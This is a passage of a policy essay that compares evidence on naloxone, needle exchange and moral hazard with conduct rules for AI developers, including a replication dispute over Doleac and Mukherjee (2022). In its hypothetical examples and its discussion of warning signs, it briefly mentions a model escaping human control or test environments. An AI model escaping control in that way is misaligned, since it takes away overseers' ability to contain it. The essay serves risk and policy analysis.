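Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, disputes that study's claim that naloxone laws encourage opioid use. He tried to reproduce the study and reports that he couldn't verify the origin of its Google data, that some of its dates for the laws were wrong, and that its statistical tests were invalid. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* adds that the hospital data had missing quarters for 15 states and didn't match the original figures for another 10. When Alexeev corrected these problems and used a stricter comparison, he found that naloxone laws had no effect on hospital emergency admissions for opioids.

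This badly weakens the best-known evidence that naloxone encourages drug use. The corrected analysis doesn't show that the laws save lives, because it covers emergency admissions, not deaths. Filter supports harm reduction and prints no reply from the two economists, so its account is one-sided. Still, a claim of moral hazard needs data that other researchers can check, and these data have so far failed such a check.

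Studies of naloxone distribution are more encouraging than studies of naloxone laws. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, a systematic review, describes a comparison of communities in Massachusetts. Opioid death rates were 27% lower in communities that trained up to 100 people per 100,000 to use naloxone than in communities that trained nobody, and 46% lower in those that trained more. In Chicago, overdose deaths more than doubled in the four years before a naloxone programme began and fell by 30% in the three years after. Neither study was randomised. The Massachusetts researchers adjusted for differences between communities, but the Chicago figures only compare deaths before and after the programme began, and deaths might have fallen anyway after such a steep rise.

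*Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* also supports wider access, and reports that its findings agree with earlier research against the moral hazard claim. Overall, the evidence that naloxone prevents deaths is stronger than the evidence that it encourages drug use. The evidence doesn't rule out a small rise in risky behaviour, but a small rise would not be a good reason to withhold the drug.

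### Protecting the risk-taker and protecting everyone else

People sometimes take more risks when they feel safer. Doleac and Mukherjee review several examples. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman predicted that drivers with seat belts would drive more dangerously and lose some of the benefit. Cohen and Einav found in 2003 that this effect was real but small compared with the lives that seat belts saved. But Cohen and Dehejia found in 2004 that car insurance caused a large increase in traffic deaths. Another study found that effective treatment for HIV more than doubled patients' number of sexual partners.

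A driver wearing a seat belt still suffers in a crash, though less badly, whereas insurance pays for the damage he does to others. This difference suggests that rules for AI developers are most likely to encourage risk if they protect developers from paying for the harm they do to others, as a certificate that blocked lawsuits would. A rule requiring a company to guard its model against theft would instead add to its expenses. The evidence on insurance therefore supports giving developers no legal shield, though one study of drivers can't show how large the effect on companies would be.

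Naloxone makes taking opioids less dangerous for the user, who might reasonably respond by taking more. Most AI safeguards protect the public rather than the developer, so the developer has less reason to take more risk in response. But the developer's staff would also die in a catastrophe, and they might work faster if a new safety test made them feel secure. Safeguards can also make a model easier to sell, and the revenue pays for the next model. This commercial effect has no real counterpart among drug users, and it could encourage development more than moral hazard does.

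### A safeguard against one danger can increase another

An AI safeguard could fail the way Packham thinks needle exchange does. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing a dangerous model to thieves and a 1% chance of building one that escapes human control. Good security might cut the first risk to 0.2% and leave the second unchanged, lowering the combined risk from about 2% to about 1.2%. But if the company's improved reputation let it expand its work until both remaining risks doubled, the combined risk would be about 2.4%, higher than the original 2%. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule should be judged by its effect on the total risk.

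Researchers on both sides of the debate over drug harm reduction agree that safer use works better when people also have a way to stop. Doleac and Mukherjee found that deaths rose more after naloxone laws in places with few treatment centres, and Fernandes and colleagues found the best results where people had both needles and substitute medication. Packham also blames the lack of treatment for part of the harm. These findings are correlations, and the naloxone result comes from disputed data. For developers, the equivalent of treatment would be a realistic way out of the race, such as a joint agreement to slow down or a regulator that can halt every company at once.

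### From counties to companies

Packham compared 79 counties that had programmes with well over a thousand others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they respond to one another. If a law made one company slow down, its rivals might speed up to take its customers, or slow down too because they faced less pressure from it. Comparing the regulated company with an unregulated rival would then give the wrong answer, because the law would have affected both. Comparing states would hardly help, since a model trained in one state can cause harm in all of them.

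Governments also tend to act when a danger is already growing, as health officials may have done when fentanyl arrived. If serious AI incidents rise after a new law, critics may blame the law for an increase that began before it. A law that requires companies to disclose incidents will also increase the number on record even if nothing else changes, much as saving people from overdoses brings more of them to hospital.

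Researchers can't study extinction by counting past cases. If a rule halved a yearly risk of 2%, as in the earlier example, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 82% to about 90%. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the rule had worked, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to study it. Researchers would have to measure warning signs instead, such as stolen models, skipped tests and escapes from test environments. But a company could reduce the number of warning signs without reducing the risk of catastrophe, especially if it learned which signs a regulator was counting.

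A mistake in drug policy is also easier to correct than one in conduct rules for AI developers. If a syringe programme leads to more overdoses, the county can close it or add naloxone, though too late for those who have died. A conduct rule that prolonged dangerous AI development might do its damage in a single, irreversible event.

### Testing the objection directly

Research on drug users can't show whether safety commitments by AI companies make people less willing to support regulation or a halt. It also can't show whether treaties restrain armies, or whether doing one good deed makes people less careful about the next. These are separate questions about different people and institutions.

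The effect on public opinion would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same description of an AI company and its estimate of the risk of catastrophe. One group would also read about the company's safety framework, and another would read about the framework along with a statement that following it doesn't entitle the company to proceed. All the groups would say whether they supported a ban, stricter rules or neither. If support for a ban was lower among people who read only about the framework, that would be some evidence for the objection from approval. If the added statement restored that support, disclaimers would be more effective than their critics think.

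Such an experiment would measure only a first reaction. It couldn't show whether voters lose interest after years of reassuring reports, or whether legislators who have passed one AI law are less willing to pass another. Researchers could study the legislators by following them over time and comparing those who worked on conduct rules with similar colleagues who didn't. They would have the same difficulty as the researchers in Montreal and Vancouver, because legislators who choose to work on AI rules are probably more worried about AI to begin with.
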